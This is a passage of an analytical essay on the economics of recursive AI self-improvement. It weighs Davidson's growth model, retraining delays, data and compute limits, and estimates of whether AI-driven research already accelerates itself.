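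In Davidson's setup, research and training each make the other more effective, so the long-run pace depends on the product of their shares of compute, which is highest when the shares are equal. Developers have so far divided their compute much less evenly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. In Davidson's setup, putting only a tenth into training would eventually make each stage take about 1.7 times as long as it would with an equal split.

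The second spreadsheet also differs from retraining from scratch because it models continual training of a single model, adding each day's training to everything the model has already received. Davidson mentions, without giving results, a version built by the researcher Ege Erdil in which every new model starts from scratch. Starting from scratch would discard the old training and delay each improvement until a run had finished, although the discarded training would matter less as new training became more efficient.

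### Improvements that need no new run

Many improvements avoid the delay. If a programmer finds a way to run a model with half the compute, a developer can run twice as many copies the same day. Better prompts and tools also work immediately, and a small fine-tuning or reinforcement learning run takes much less time than a full training run. Davidson applies such gains instantly in the version without retraining, but he doesn't model a mixture in which only some improvements need a new run. With three doublings needed for the pace to double, a realistic mixture would probably finish between his 5 and 16 months.

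How close it came to five would depend on how long the fast improvements could continue. On suitable tasks, tools and prompts can improve performance as much as a severalfold increase in training compute, but their gains overlap. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model doesn't change. For example, an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold might find some gains but is very unlikely to keep finding them indefinitely. Chan and colleagues list repeatedly improving one model after pre-training as a possible way to avoid long training runs, but say it is unclear how far this can go.

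In the growth model, a one-off gain would speed up progress only modestly. If the pace of progress doubles after five doublings of software, a tenfold improvement, which is about 3.3 doublings, would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. Some gains also have a hard limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already uses half of a processor's capacity and so can be made at most twice as fast.

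The largest inventions, such as a new architecture, may most need a new training run. Adaptation could therefore make the early stages much faster while still leaving the most important steps delayed by retraining.

This also makes release dates a poor measure of the loop's length. Cursor built Composer 1.5 on the same pre-trained model as the previous version, so the time between the two releases is not evidence of how long pre-training takes. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times for pre-training and reinforcement learning separately.

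### Limits from data and compute

AI systems that do research would also need data to train their successors. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) identifies two likely problems. Today's models understand current methods partly because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them, but no such material will exist for a method an AI system has just invented. Developers have also improved their data largely by collecting expert human work, which becomes less useful once models surpass the experts.

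Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without preventing acceleration, because they should make every step harder by about the same proportion. In the toy example, if every doubling took 50% longer, the first three would take 3, 2.25 and 1.7 months instead of 2, 1.5 and 1.1, and the total would rise from 8 months to 12. Each doubling would still take three-quarters as long as the last, whereas retraining changes that ratio.

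The author would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it assumes the handicap stays constant. If each new method were harder to learn about than the last, the doublings might stop getting shorter.

Fixed compute is the more serious obstacle to an explosion. Some efficiency gains, like the Transformer's, depend on training runs continuing to grow. Forethought concedes that software progress might have been half as fast with constant training compute, which would halve *r* and could well prevent an explosion. Halving Davidson's estimate of 1.25 gives about 0.6, and halving even the highest of the three central estimates, 1.9, gives 0.95. With *r* below 1, progress would slow down no matter how quickly developers could retrain.

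### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems could already accelerate their own progress even if human labour and compute stopped growing. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the increase in research productivity from one more point on Epoch's Capabilities Index, and the number of points gained when algorithms become more efficient. Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product is above 1.

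They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third quantity at 6.5 points per natural-log unit of efficiency, or about 15 points for a tenfold gain. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each index point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The paper estimates that the actual figure is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold increase in productivity. Spread over the 16 points, that increase gives the 9% estimate and makes the product about 0.56. The paper considers the engineers' figure very likely too high. A twofold increase would make the product only 0.28.

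We can use the same numbers to test Davidson's assumption that productivity rises in proportion to effective compute. Doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 index points. If each point raises productivity by 15%, productivity roughly doubles, as he assumes, but if each point raises it by 9%, it grows by less than half. The comparison is somewhat unfair to him, because his model begins after AI has taken over all the research, while people still do much of it today.

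The 15% threshold is uncertain. Within Meta's LLaMA generations, ten times the compute added only about ten points, which would raise the threshold to 23%. If the returns to research were 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 8%, just below the estimated 9%. The evidence suggests the loop is still too weak, mainly because the 9% is probably an overestimate, but the margin isn't wide.

The effect of each index point also seems to be growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That could mean AI has become much more valuable in research. It also means research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If they are, and algorithms aren't improving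 correspondingly faster, the returns to research have fallen below 1.
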